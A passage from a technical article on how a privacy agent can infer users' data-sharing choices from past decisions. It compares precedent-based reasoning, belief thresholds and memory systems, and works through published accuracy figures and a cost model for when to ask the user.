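With weights A, decision 1 scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.75 and decision 3 scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the agent sends the number. With weights B, decision 1 scores 0.55 and decision 3 scores 0.75, so the agent refuses. The other two decisions involve neither a booking nor marketing. If the agent adds nothing to their scores for that, they can't score above 0.6 under either set of weights.

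Both sets of weights are reasonable. Weights A suit someone who shares whatever a task needs, which was the most common reason phone users gave for allowing a request. Weights B suit someone who worries mainly about what happens to their data afterwards. Both winning scores are well above 0.6, so the agent could not tell from a threshold that the answer depends on the weights.

The user's past decisions don't show which set of weights is right. Unlike decision 1, decision 3 involved marketing and no booking, so either difference could explain the refusal. Weights estimated from a survey would reflect what matters to people on average, but this user may be different.

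An agent can detect the problem by trying several plausible sets of weights. If the answer changes, it can escalate to the user and present both precedents, as HYPO and CATO do: "You gave a restaurant your number for a booking, but refused when it was for marketing. This hotel wants it for both." The agent might also ask the hotel to confirm the booking without sending offers. If the hotel agrees, decision 1 is again the closest under any reasonable weights.

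## Conflicting decisions and changes of mind

Suppose a user agrees to give three restaurants their phone number to confirm bookings, then starts getting nuisance calls and refuses when a fourth restaurant asks for it. A fifth restaurant then asks for the number for a booking. The record contains three approvals and one refusal of what looks like the same request, but nothing about the calls. The *a fortiori* rule therefore requires the agent both to send the number, because of the approvals, and to withhold it, because of the refusal.

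### How courts choose between clashing precedents

Case law contains contradictions too. In the trade-secret example from Di Florio and colleagues, the plaintiff won despite having told outsiders the secret. They add a second, otherwise identical case in which the plaintiff had told nobody and was deceived by the defendant, but lost. In a new case, the plaintiff told outsiders and was also deceived. The new case is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first case, which the plaintiff won, and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, which the defendant won, so the facts alone can't settle it.

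Courts then look at who decided each case and when. Under a principle that American courts use, the most recent decision of the highest court prevails, partly because political, economic or social changes may have altered a court's approach. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, turned this into a formal procedure, which they refined in 2025. A court facing a clash takes roughly these steps:

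1. It keeps only the decisions that bind it. Those of higher courts do, and its own may.
2. It drops any decision that a court with the power to do so has overruled.
3. It drops any of its own decisions made *per incuriam* (Latin for "through lack of care"), which means in ignorance of a binding precedent.
4. Of those left, it follows the highest court's latest decision.

The 2025 version includes an example in which a High Court judge in England has six relevant decisions, four for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. Two, one for each side, come from County Courts, whose decisions bind nobody. The Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiff but later overruled itself. Another court ruled for the plaintiff without the authority to depart from that later ruling. That leaves the Supreme Court's ruling for the defendant and a lower court's ruling for the plaintiff, so the defendant wins despite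 the four-to-two count. The procedure fails only if the highest court issued conflicting decisions at about the same time, such as in the same week.

A user's past decisions all come from one person, so none outranks another the way a higher court's ruling outranks a lower court's. When decisions conflict, an agent can choose between them only by when they were made, by their context or by asking the user.

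If the agent is a lower court and the user is the only court above it, the agent should follow the refusal because it is the user's latest decision. The UK Supreme Court can depart from its own decisions when that seems right, and a user is at least as free to do so. The refusal therefore overruled the approvals. Even if the user's own decisions bound the user, the agent would still have to refuse, because in the model of Di Florio and colleagues a lower court can't ignore a higher court's latest decision for being *per incuriam*.

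But overruling is an imperfect model for a change of mind. A court overrules a decision because it was wrong, whereas the user may think the three approvals were right when they gave them. A court also explains what it is overruling, while the user's refusal doesn't show whether they would now refuse a garage or a hotel. If the refusal did overrule the restaurant approvals, the agent should also stop relying on anything it inferred from them.

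### What a contradictory record still settles

The original reason model allows only decisions that leave the record consistent. Taken literally, one contradiction anywhere in the record would rule out every later decision, even those about unrelated data. Canavotto studies a less demanding rule, suggested by Horty, under which a new decision must not add any inconsistency.

An inconsistency is a pair of opposing reasons that the record ranks both ways, each above the other. If Γ is the record, c is the new decision and inc(Γ) is the set of inconsistencies in Γ, then c is permitted if:

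inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

Suppose the user approved one request because the restaurant needed the number (n), although the number identified them (i). They later refused a request with the same two factors because of i. The record now ranks {n} above {i} and {i} above {n}. Here is how it applies to three new requests, where t means that the user trusts the restaurant and o means that the restaurant passes its customer list to an advertiser:

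| Facts of the new request | Share because of {n} | Refuse because of {i} | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, i | permitted | permitted | either |
| n, i, o | adds an inconsistency | permitted | must refuse |
| n, t, i | permitted | adds an inconsistency | must share |

In the request with the advertiser, sharing would rank {n} above {i, o}. The earlier refusal already ranks {i, o} above {n}, because adding o can't weaken the case against sharing. No past decision ranks them the other way, so sharing would create a new inconsistency. The same reasoning in reverse requires the agent to share with the trusted restaurant. The contradiction lets the agent decide either way only in the request that repeats the disputed facts.

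Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permitted, however inconsistent the record is, and that the record never requires both outcomes at once. An agent can therefore use its record without first removing every contradiction. Checking a decision is also quick. With 40 approvals and 20 refusals on record, it takes at most 100 comparisons between reasons.

The check uses two kinds of past decision. A "defeater" reached the opposite outcome for a reason that is also present in the new request, and its facts included the reason for the new decision. A "supporter" reached the same outcome on facts that favored it no more strongly than those of the new request. The new decision is forbidden if it has a defeater and no supporter. If both outcomes are permitted even though each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that has fewer defeaters and at least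 as many supporters as the other.

For the fifth restaurant, this test favours sharing. If the only relevant factors are n and i, sharing has three supporters and one defeater, while refusing has one supporter and three defeaters. The test gives the refusal no extra weight for being the most recent decision.

### Votes, dates and doubt

ARIEL also favours sharing, because it counts the past answers that carry over, and three of the four are approvals. Flemings and colleagues mention that a designer could make ARIEL escalate whenever approvals and refusals both carry over.

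Weighting every answer equally is hard to justify. Suppose the ratios estimated earlier for commands, about 1.12 for an approval and 4.5 for a refusal, also held for data requests. If the answers were independent, three approvals would have a combined ratio of 1.12³ ≈ 1.4, so a single refusal would outweigh them.

Voting also makes it hard for a user to change the outcome. With three approvals and no refusals on record, ARIEL would have sent the number to the fourth restaurant without asking, so the user could only have refused by stepping in. The vote would then be three to one, and ARIEL would keep sending the number. It would start asking only after the user had stepped in twice more to tie the vote.

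Majorities are often narrow. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested fixed rules on the stored memories of invented users. In 193 of their cases, what the user wanted depended on a context that the request didn't mention. A majority vote was tied in 28.0 percent of these cases, and the margin was at most one in 71.5 percent.

Another approach is to treat conflict as a reason for doubt. Kökciyan and Yolum, in *Taking Situation-Based Privacy Decisions* (2022), present PAS, a privacy assistant for internet-connected devices such as cameras and presence sensors. PAS groups similar past requests into contexts and counts the approvals, r, and refusals, s, in each. It then calculates a degree of belief in sharing, b, and a degree of disbelief, d:

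b = β × cert(r, s)
d = (1 − β) × cert(r, s)
β = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The certainty, cert(r, s), runs from 0 to 1. It is low when there are few decisions or when approvals and refusals are nearly balanced. If a request clearly belongs to one context and the gap between b and d is below a chosen threshold, PAS asks the user.

For three approvals and one refusal, β is 4/6 and the certainty is about 0.35, so the gap is about 0.12. Kökciyan and Yolum tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. PAS would decide about the fifth restaurant by itself at a threshold of 0.1, but would ask the user at 0.2 or above.

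The gap also depends on how much evidence there is. Three approvals with no refusal give a gap of only 0.28, so at a threshold of 0.3 PAS would ask the user even though no decisions conflict. PAS also adds its own decisions to the counts, which can make the record look less conflicted when the user has said nothing new. If it sent the number to the fifth restaurant, the counts would become four and one, and the gap would grow to about 0.18.

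Kökciyan and Yolum tried PAS on 25 people with 14 scenarios each, filling out each person's record with decisions by people who had similar privacy concerns. Sixteen of the participants shared in between a third and two thirds of the scenarios. For them, PAS was right 57 percent of the time without asking. At the highest threshold, it passed an average of 4.3 scenarios to the user, and accuracy rose to 74 percent, with the user's answers counted as correct. By these figures, PAS would have been wrong on about 55 percent of the scenarios it passed on, compared with 43 percent of all scenarios, so conflict was only a modest predictor of the assistant's mistakes for this group.

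The methods disagree about the fifth restaurant:

| Method | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Majority vote (ARIEL) | sends the number |
| Supporters and defeaters (Canavotto) | sends the number |
| Latest decision of the highest court (Di Florio and colleagues) | refuses |
| Belief and disbelief (PAS) | decides alone at a threshold of 0.1, asks at 0.2 or above |
| Escalation on any conflict | asks |

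### Three explanations for one refusal

Which method is right depends on why the user refused. The vote gives the right answer if the refusal was a mistake, and the latest decision gives it if the user has changed their mind. The user may also have refused because of something about the fourth restaurant that the agent didn't record, in which case the answer depends on whether the fifth restaurant shares it. *HabitusMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, starts from the similar problem that stored fragments of a user's history don't show which preference is current, or whether an instruction was meant for one occasion or permanently.

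A rough calculation shows how much one refusal can tell the agent. Suppose the user's answers match their wishes 80 percent of the time, and there was a 10 percent chance that they had changed their mind since the last booking. Ignoring unrecorded differences, the chance that the refusal reflects a real change is:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

A mistake is therefore still the more likely explanation. If mistakes are independent, a second refusal raises the chance of a real change to 64 percent. If the agent knew about the nuisance calls and put the initial chance of a change at 50 percent, a single refusal would raise it to 80 percent. The way the user refused also matters, because a user who steps in to stop a disclosure is much less likely to have made a mistake than one who taps a button on a prompt.

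An unrecorded difference can make consistent decisions look contradictory. Suppose the fourth restaurant takes bookings through a website that the user blames for the calls. If the agent records this as a factor, w, the refusal ranks {w} above {n}, which doesn't conflict with the approvals. Under the reason model, the agent must then refuse if the fifth restaurant uses the same website, but must send the number if the restaurant takes bookings directly and there is no new reason to refuse. Following the majority of past decisions, or the most recent one, would give the same answer in both cases.

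Such differences are probably common. *Taste for Privacy* (2026), which surveyed 782 American college students over seven periods in 2023 and 2024, treats willingness to share as varying with the context and the recipient, not as a fixed trait. Wu and colleagues found that many people's decisions were entirely consistent within an area of life, but some privacy-conscious people's decisions varied a great deal. A lone refusal suggests a mistake or a change of mind when someone usually answers the same way, but when their answers vary, it may well come from a difference that the five fields don't capture.

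The agent could look for the following evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What to do with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | the user reverses the refusal at once, or approves the next few similar requests | disregard the refusal |
| Changed preference | the user refuses different restaurants, or asks businesses to delete the number | stop relying on the old approvals |
| Unrecorded difference | refusals share some feature, and approvals continue where it is absent | keep all the decisions and record the feature |

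Some of this evidence is hard to get. An agent that sends the number automatically won't see whether the user would have refused other restaurants. It might notice the nuisance calls if it could read the user's call history, but the user may not want it to search their calls for clues about their privacy preferences.

Asking the user is more direct, provided the question covers all three explanations. If the agent asks only whether to share the number with the fifth restaurant, it gets just one more yes or no. It could ask, "You gave three restaurants your number but refused the last one. Should I stop giving it to restaurants, was it something about that one, or was it a mistake?" This question takes longer to read, but the answer can settle many later requests.

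### Detecting a change of mind

Some recent memory systems try to detect changes in a user's preferences. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) compares a short-term average of a user's behaviour with a long-term one and treats a large gap between them as a sign of change. In the restaurant example, each approval could score 1 and each refusal 0. The short-term average could cover the last two decisions, and the long-term average could move a fifth of the way towards each new score. The averages would then be 0.5 and 0.8 after the refusal, and 0 and 0.64 after a second one, so the gap would grow from 0.3 to 0.64. The gap would be the same if both refusals involved the website that the user blamed for the calls, so it can indicate a change without identifying what changed.

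Sometimes an event should alert the agent before the user makes a new decision. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests models on conversations in which an event implies a new preference that the user has not yet stated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which later information makes an old memory out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg.

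The best general model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2 percent of the time. When the old and new information concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it scored 92 percent if asked directly whether the old information still held, but only 30 percent if the question presupposed that it did. This is a concern for an agent told to "book a table the usual way", because that instruction presupposes the user's old choices still stand. Newer models may do much better.

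Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMEM, which reviews old memories whenever new information arrives. It decides whether to keep each one, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. With the same small language model, this raised overall accuracy from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. The "unknown" label is useful for a disclosure agent, which can then stop relying on old approvals without assuming that the user now wants the opposite. But CUPMEM scored only 32 to 43 percent when it had to apply a change that the question didn't hint at, and a restaurant's request for a phone number wouldn't hint at one either.

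Memory systems can also lose the evidence of a conflict. Yang and colleagues tested four systems that extract memories from conversations, which preserved the whole conflict in 46.2 to 91.7 percent of cases. If a system summarized the three approvals and the refusal as "shares phone number with restaurants", the agent would not see the conflict. Even when models had all the evidence, they were better at noticing conflicts than at acting on them. All five models tested were weakest at asking a question that would settle the matter.

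One part of the *MemSyco-Bench* test (2026) always treats following the newer preference as correct, so a high score shows that an agent can replace an old preference, but not that it can recognise a mistake or an exception. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) looks at gradual change in real online behaviour. In about 8 percent of the histories it analysed, an interest was growing, and in 13 percent one was fading. Most of this research concerns tastes and routines, not disclosures. Flemings and colleagues knew of no public dataset that tracks people's privacy preferences over time, and ARIEL can't detect changes in them.

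### Approvals that expire

A precedent normally stays in force until a court overrules it, but a designer can give stored approvals an expiry date. The user can also choose how long an answer lasts. *PrivacySIM* describes a survey of 203 American adults that offered four answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share. "Share but ask next time" settles one request without setting a precedent. If the user had given the three restaurant approvals this way, they would not have conflicted with the refusal.

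Short expiry periods keep the record current but require more prompts. Suppose an agent relies on 60 stored approvals, and the user has a 10 percent chance each year of changing their mind about each one. If the agent reconfirms each approval once a year, it asks 60 questions a year, and at any time about 5 percent of the approvals, or three of them, are out of date. If it reconfirms them monthly, only about 0.4 percent are out of date, but it asks 720 questions a year. With that many prompts, the user would probably renew some approvals out of habit.

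Flemings and colleagues suggest that the agent periodically ask the user to confirm its decision. This would give fresh evidence to an agent that usually shares data automatically. But if the agent checked one request in ten at random, and the user had changed their mind about sharing their phone number, it would send the number nine more times, on average, before asking. The agent could check more often for sensitive data and less often for phone numbers sent to restaurants.

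Events are probably a better trigger than dates for reconfirming approvals. If the user changes their phone number, ends a relationship or hears that a company has leaked its customers' details, the agent can reconfirm only the affected approvals. An unexpected refusal can also be a trigger. After the user refused the fourth restaurant, the agent could have suspended automatic sharing of the number with restaurants and asked at the next booking.

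## How often inferred decisions are right, and when the agent should ask

Rules for following, comparing and updating past decisions are useful only if the agent does what the user would have chosen. Several research groups have tested this by hiding some of a person's answers and predicting them from the rest. Accuracy ranges from about 60 percent to over 90 percent and depends heavily on whether the system may leave some requests undecided.

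### ARIEL's test

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys in which people judged whether particular disclosures were acceptable. One covered home voice assistants, with questions such as whether the assistant's provider may send the content of the user's email to the user's partner. The other covered student data, with questions such as whether a professor may tell a student's parents about poor grades. Neither survey described an AI agent acting for the participant.

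The test used 500 people from the smart-home survey and 302 from the education survey. For each person, 60 answers served as the record and 10 as new requests, which gave 5,000 smart-home requests and 3,020 education requests to predict. The researchers left out questions that people answered neutrally or said made no sense, so the test skipped some requests on which people had no clear view.

With GPT-5 as its language model, ARIEL's F1 score was 87.4 for approvals and 94.2 for refusals on the smart-home survey, and 84.8 and 89.2 on the education survey. These scores cover only the requests that ARIEL decided, which were 76 percent of the smart-home requests and 53 percent of those in the education survey. Coverage was probably lower on the education survey because it had more distinct requests (1,411 against 825), so sixty past answers left more new requests without a precedent that differed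 in at most one field.

General norms did badly on both surveys. On the education survey, GPT-5 scored 62.9 for approvals using only its own knowledge of norms, while an agent that approved everything would have scored 62.7. Adding a list of norms from the survey raised the score for refusals from 55.6 to 69.2, but refusing everything would have scored 70.4. On the smart-home survey, GPT-5 scored 78.3 for refusals, while refusing everything would have scored 78.6. On the education survey, when GPT-5 saw the person's 60 earlier answers instead, it scored 74.0 for approvals and 82.9 for refusals.

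The headline result is that ARIEL cuts error by up to 40.6 percent. It comes from comparing ARIEL with a version of GPT-5 that saw the record and could answer "undetermined". On the education survey, that version scored 74.4 for approvals and ARIEL scored 84.8. If the distance from a perfect 100 counts as the error, the reduction is:

(84.8 − 74.4) / (100 − 74.4) = 10.4 / 25.6 ≈ 40.6 percent

The same calculation gives between 20 and 37 percent for the other pairings of a large model with a survey. But the two systems did not answer the same set of requests, since GPT-5 answered 2,961 of the 3,020 and ARIEL only 1,603.

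### Where the improvement comes from

Flemings and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with the record and no option to abstain, and scored it separately on the requests that ARIEL decided and those it escalated. They report F1 scores, but the two scores together determine the error rate, because every wrong answer lowers both. If A is the score for approvals and R the score for refusals, each written as a fraction, the share of wrong answers is:

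1 / (1 + A / (2 − 2A) + R / (2 − 2R))

For GPT-5 on all the education requests, this is 1 / (1 + 1.42 + 2.42), or 20.6 percent. Here are the results for both surveys:

| | Education: approvals (F1) | Education: refusals (F1) | Education: wrong | Smart home: approvals (F1) | Smart home: refusals (F1) | Smart home: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all requests | 74.0 | 82.9 | 20.6% | 79.0 | 90.6 | 13.0% |
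| GPT-5, requests ARIEL decides | 82.0 | 88.6 | 14.0% | 85.7 | 94.0 | 8.5% |
| ARIEL, requests ARIEL decides | 84.8 | 89.2 | 12.6% | 87.4 | 94.2 | 7.9% |
| GPT-5, requests ARIEL escalates | 65.3 | 76.4 | 28.1% | 60.4 | 79.2 | 27.3% |

On the education survey, GPT-5's F1 score for approvals rises from 74.0 to 82.0 when the only change is to leave out the requests that ARIEL would escalate. ARIEL's reasoning adds another 2.8 points. About three quarters of the total gain comes from choosing which requests to decide, and on the smart-home survey the share is four fifths. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranges from 62 to 98 percent. On identical education requests, ARIEL reduces GPT-5's F1 error from 18.0 to 15.2 points, a 16 percent reduction, which is well below the 40.6 percent figure.

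So the *a fortiori* rule seems more useful for testing whether the record settles a request than for working out the answer. GPT-5 was poor at judging this unaided. When it could answer "undetermined", it did so for about 2 percent of requests in each survey, although it was wrong on more than a quarter of the requests that ARIEL escalated.

ARIEL also lets a user trace each decision to particular past requests, which isn't possible with a model's unexplained yes or no. It helps small models too, which matters to people who want to keep a log of their privacy decisions on their own device. With Gemma 3 4B, ARIEL scored 80.4 for approvals on the education survey, compared with 63.4 for the same model given only the record and the option to abstain. Some of that gain must again come from skipping hard requests, though there is no breakdown for Gemma.

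A shorter record mostly means more questions for the user. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the researchers cut the smart-home record from 60 past requests to 20, ARIEL's score for approvals fell by 3.4 points, while the score of the model that could abstain fell by 8.8. ARIEL's score fell less partly because it decided far fewer requests once fewer of them had a close enough precedent.

### Forty wrong answers

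To find out what goes wrong, Flemings and colleagues read 40 errors from the smart-home survey, 20 made by ARIEL and 20 by Gemini 2.5 Pro when it worked directly from the record and explained its reasoning.

| Cause | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | ARIEL |
|---|---|---|
| Treated different values as equivalent | 14 | |
| Refused when it should have abstained | 5 | |
| Ranked values in the wrong order | | 10 |
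| Put a value on the wrong level of a ranking | | 5 |
| The person's own answers conflicted | 1 | 5 |

Most of Gemini's errors were like the earlier example, in which it treated housemates like close friends. ARIEL's most common error was misranking values that rarely appear in the record.

A lawyer would recognise the mistake in the five wrongful refusals. In one case, the user had approved sending email content to advertising agencies as long as there were some safeguards. The new request had none, and Gemini concluded that the user would refuse. But the missing safeguards are only a reason to distinguish the earlier approvals, that is, to treat them as not applying. That leaves the question open, so the agent should ask.

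The conflicting answers are harder to resolve. One person refused to share their bank details with "business and finance skills" (add-ons to a voice assistant) for making transactions, but agreed to share them when no purpose was stated. ARIEL and Gemini both predicted a refusal in the second case, since a request with no purpose looks like a weaker case for sharing. The person may have misread one of the questions. Or they may have disliked an add-on making transactions, in which case the purpose counted against sharing and the ranking was wrong. Flemings and colleagues say that telling these two explanations apart is the fundamental difficulty. Even a better model could not do so from the yes and no alone.

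The proportions are rough because they come from only twenty errors per method. The explanations may also have done some harm. Predictions from the record were consistently worse when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, because it made false claims about what the user wanted and then relied on them.

### Predicting how much detail someone accepts

Guo and colleagues set a harder test in *CIDER*, which has 14,850 judgments. Each disclosure has nine versions, which combine three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of 12 models, rising from about 62 to 72 percent when given six past scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close behind and gained the most from the past scenarios, rising from 60.6 to 72.0 percent. The small model Llama 3.1 8B reached only 57.8 percent, compared with about 50 percent for always answering yes.

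These figures are much lower than ARIEL's, but the tasks are very different. Every *CIDER* scenario involves a breach of privacy norms, none closely repeats an earlier one, and the models had to answer every time. The *a fortiori* rule would settle few such requests. More history helped the best models. GPT-5.4 reached 65.4 percent with one past scenario and 71.1 percent with four, though the last two added little. These models, from early 2026, are newer than the ones in ARIEL's test. Later models may well do better, but they will face the same inconsistencies in people's answers.

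Past decisions can also change which kind of mistake a model makes, and overall accuracy does not show this. For the most detailed and fully identified version of a message, GPT-5.4 without any history wrongly approved 2 percent of the disclosures that people rejected and wrongly refused 91 percent of those they accepted. With six past scenarios, it wrongly approved 10 percent and wrongly refused 55 percent. The history made the model much more useful to people who were willing to share, but also about five times as likely to release something that a person wanted to withhold. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer mistakes of both kinds on all nine versions when given the history.

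People accepted that version 29 percent of the time. Out of 100 such disclosures, GPT-5.4 with the history would approve about 13 correctly (45 percent of 29) and 7 wrongly (10 percent of 71). It would approve only about 20 of the 100, yet roughly one in three of those approvals would be wrong.

Guo and colleagues also looked at 433 cases in which a model got all nine versions of a scenario wrong. In 261 of them, the model rejected every version and the person had accepted them all. In 64, the model accepted every version and the person had rejected them all. Some of these errors occurred because the model followed a general norm over the person's record. GPT-5.4 predicted that one participant would reject every version of a message in which a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem, on the grounds that coaches have a duty of confidentiality. The participant had accepted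 them all. In other cases, a model relied on the assumption that people are comfortable sharing facts about themselves, or applied the most common answer in the record to a scenario it didn't fit.

Another common failure was to turn the record into a rule that was too simple. Qwen3.5-9B found that one participant usually said yes to senders they trusted, and it approved all nine versions of a close friend's message about his investments, though the participant had rejected every one. This is again the problem of choosing the level of generality. The model chose a ratio that fitted the past cases but was far too broad.

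The appendices to *CIDER* give the most direct evidence on whether people follow the ordering that the *a fortiori* rule assumes. In 81.3 percent of the 1,650 sets of answers, acceptance never rose as the message became more detailed, and in 79.1 percent it never rose as the message became more identifying. Each ordering therefore fails in about a fifth of the sets, for instance when someone accepts a detailed message but rejects a vaguer one about the same thing.

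The share of *a fortiori* inferences that fail could be lower than a fifth, because one odd answer can be enough to break the ordering in a set, and the other inferences from that set may still hold. Some odd answers must be slips. Others may be sincere, because a vague message about someone's troubles can invite worse guesses than a full account. Still, the exceptions are common enough that an agent should not treat "less detail" as a guarantee of consent when the stakes are high.

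### Predicting permissions

Wu and colleagues built a permission assistant that combines a language model's analysis of the user's record with predictions from similar users. It was right 85.1 percent of the time on 7,563 decisions by 181 people. They counted only "always share" and "never share" answers, which are probably the easiest to predict. An assistant that shared everything would have been right 69.3 percent of the time, because people chose "always share" for that percentage of requests.

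Accuracy varied widely between users. It averaged 97.6 percent for the fifth of users whom the assistant predicted best and 69.7 percent for the fifth it predicted worst. The assistant was right 49 percent of the time about one person, who readily shared data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but mostly refused for shopping, finance and social ones. The researchers suspect that it applied the pattern from one group of tasks to the other.

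Some agents learn from a description of the user's preferences instead of past decisions. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked 307 people to write a short privacy statement and then make decisions about phone apps, 14,682 in all. GPT-4o agreed with people's decisions 66.5 percent of the time without the statements and 70.4 percent with them. The largest increase for any one person was 55 percentage points, while agreement fell by 33 points for another. The statements made the model more cautious overall. The share of decisions in which GPT-4o allowed something the person had refused fell from 16.4 to 10.4 percent, while the opposite mistake became slightly more common.

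The study also gives reason to doubt what these accuracy figures measure. The researchers showed participants some of the model's decisions, with its reasons. In 611 of these cases, the model had contradicted the participant over whether to allow access at all, and participants now sided with the model 49 percent of the time and against it 42 percent. They sided with the model in 60 percent of the cases where it refused access they had allowed, but in only 27 percent of the cases where it allowed access they had refused. The model's reasons may have helped them notice something they had missed, or may just have been persuasive. Either way, many of the "errors" were disagreements with a first answer that the person no longer fully stood by. Allowing for this, Groschupp and colleagues put the model's success rate at between 79 and 99 percent, depending on the type of request.

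Predicting a person's reasons appears to be harder than predicting their decisions. *PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used people's past comments on the technology forum Hacker News to predict which of 14 privacy concerns they would raise about a new story. Its F1 score was 47.3 out of 100, compared with 44.9 for a simpler method that retrieved relevant old comments and 33.5 for a model given no information about the person. The system ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and the task did not involve sharing any data. But an agent that guesses why its user approved something has much the same task, usually with far less text.

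### When a question is worth asking

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, found that the commercial ones tend to make users choose between constant permission requests and automated AI checks. An agent with a record of the user's past decisions can instead infer some answers and ask about the rest, provided it can tell which questions are worth the interruption.

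Suppose the agent has inferred an answer. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, H the harm if it is, and C the cost of interrupting the user. Acting without asking has an expected harm of p × H, so the agent should ask if:

p × H > C

If harm is measured in interruptions, C is 1 and H is the number of needless questions the user would put up with to avoid the mistake. If wrongly giving a restaurant the user's phone number is as bad as 10 interruptions, the agent should ask when its chance of error is above 1 in 10. If wrongly sending someone the user's blood test results is as bad as 500, it should ask when the chance is above 1 in 500. No system described here is nearly that reliable, so the agent should ask about blood tests unless the user has already approved practically the same request.

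The rule can also be used to judge when ARIEL's caution is worthwhile. On 100 education requests, GPT-5 working alone makes 20.6 mistakes. ARIEL decides 53 of the requests, making 6.7 mistakes, and asks the user about the other 47. If the user answers correctly, those questions prevent 13.9 mistakes, or one for every 3.4 questions. The ratio is about the same in the smart-home survey, where 24 questions prevent 6.9 mistakes. ARIEL is therefore a better choice than letting GPT-5 decide everything only for users who think an average mistake is worse than three or four interruptions.

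Wu and colleagues could set their assistant to act only on high-confidence predictions. At a strict setting, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but it decided only 25.9 percent of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would ask the user about 74, most of which it would have decided correctly, and prevent around 13 mistakes, or one for every 5.5 questions.

To apply the rule, an agent needs an estimate of p for each request, and average accuracy is a poor substitute because users differ so much. A language model's confidence may help, but it isn't reliable. Groschupp and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more confident when more people had made the same decision (a correlation of 0.51), but they found no such relationship for GPT-4.1. A designer should therefore check a model's confidence against what the user says when asked. If the user overturns three in ten of the answers that the model rated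 90 percent certain, then p for such answers is about 0.3.

The user's reply can be wrong too, as the evidence on inattentive tapping showed. If e is the chance of a wrong reply, asking removes only part of the risk, and the condition becomes:

(p − e) × H > C

With p at 10 percent and H at 20, the expected harm is 2, so asking looks worthwhile. If the user answers prompts wrongly 6 percent of the time (e), the benefit of asking falls to 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, and the agent should not ask. Each extra prompt is likely to raise e a little, so an agent that asks too much also reduces the value of its important questions.

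The user's answer to a question goes into the record and can settle later requests. If asking once about giving restaurants a phone number means the agent doesn't have to ask at the next three bookings, the question is worth asking even when a wrong guess this time would do little harm. Questions are therefore more useful early on and for requests that come up often.

### Why sharing and refusing need different thresholds

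A wrongful disclosure usually does more harm than a wrongful refusal, so using the same H for both mistakes would make the agent either too willing to share data or too hesitant to carry out tasks.

Let r be the chance that the user would refuse the request. The agent has three options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Share | r × H_share |
| Refuse | (1 − r) × H_refuse |
| Ask | C |

The cheapest option is to share if r is below C / H_share, to refuse if r is above 1 − C / H_refuse, and to ask if r is in between. Here are three examples, with harms again counted in interruptions:

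| Request | H_share | H_refuse | Share if r is below | Refuse if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode to a grocery service, to deliver an order | 2 | 3 | 50% | 67% |
| Phone number to a restaurant, to confirm a booking | 10 | 4 | 10% | 75% |
| Blood test results to the user's doctor, for treatment | 500 | 50 | 0.2% | 98% |

The harm figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The agent decides almost all postcode requests on its own. It asks about nearly every blood test request, because wrongly disclosing a result and wrongly withholding it are both serious mistakes. If a wrongful refusal would bother the user less than a question, as is probably true of most marketing requests, the agent should never ask. It should refuse unless it is very sure that the user would agree.

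Readers can rarely tell from published scores how often an agent's approvals and refusals are each wrong, but in a few cases they can work it out. Participants accepted 1,765 of the 5,000 smart-home requests. Combined with GPT-5's F1 scores, this implies that GPT-5, working from the record with no option to abstain, wrongly refused about 545 requests and wrongly approved about 105. On the education survey, it wrongly refused roughly 490 and wrongly approved roughly 130. The model already leaned strongly towards refusing, which is not obvious from the F1 scores alone.

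Wu and colleagues' assistant also wrongly refused more often than it wrongly approved, roughly 780 times against 350. Only 7.2 percent of its approvals were wrong, compared with about 28 percent of its refusals. For the phone number in the table above, acting on a predicted yes has an expected harm of 0.072 × 10 = 0.72, which is less than the burden of asking. Acting on a predicted no has an expected harm of 0.28 × 4 = 1.1, which is slightly more. The agent should therefore send the number when it predicts a yes and ask when it predicts a no, even though wrongly disclosing the number is worse than wrongly withholding it.

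That advice would be wrong for a more private person. The assistant's approvals were reliable largely because its users approved most requests. Suppose someone would accept only 30 percent of requests, and the assistant still wrongly approves 15.2 percent of what they would refuse and wrongly refuses 14.8 percent of what they would accept. Then about 29 percent of its approvals would be wrong, but only 7 percent of its refusals. The expected harm of sending the phone number rises to 2.9, so the agent should ask before sharing but can refuse without asking. A threshold that suits the average user therefore exposes the people who care most about privacy. Wu and colleagues suggest setting confidence thresholds separately for each user or area of life, which would help if the record is long enough to show how private the user is.

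### Users with no history

Flemings and colleagues did not test ARIEL on new users, who have no precedents. For these users, they suggest either falling back on general norms, which their own results show to be weak, or finding the smallest set of questions that would reveal a person's preferences.

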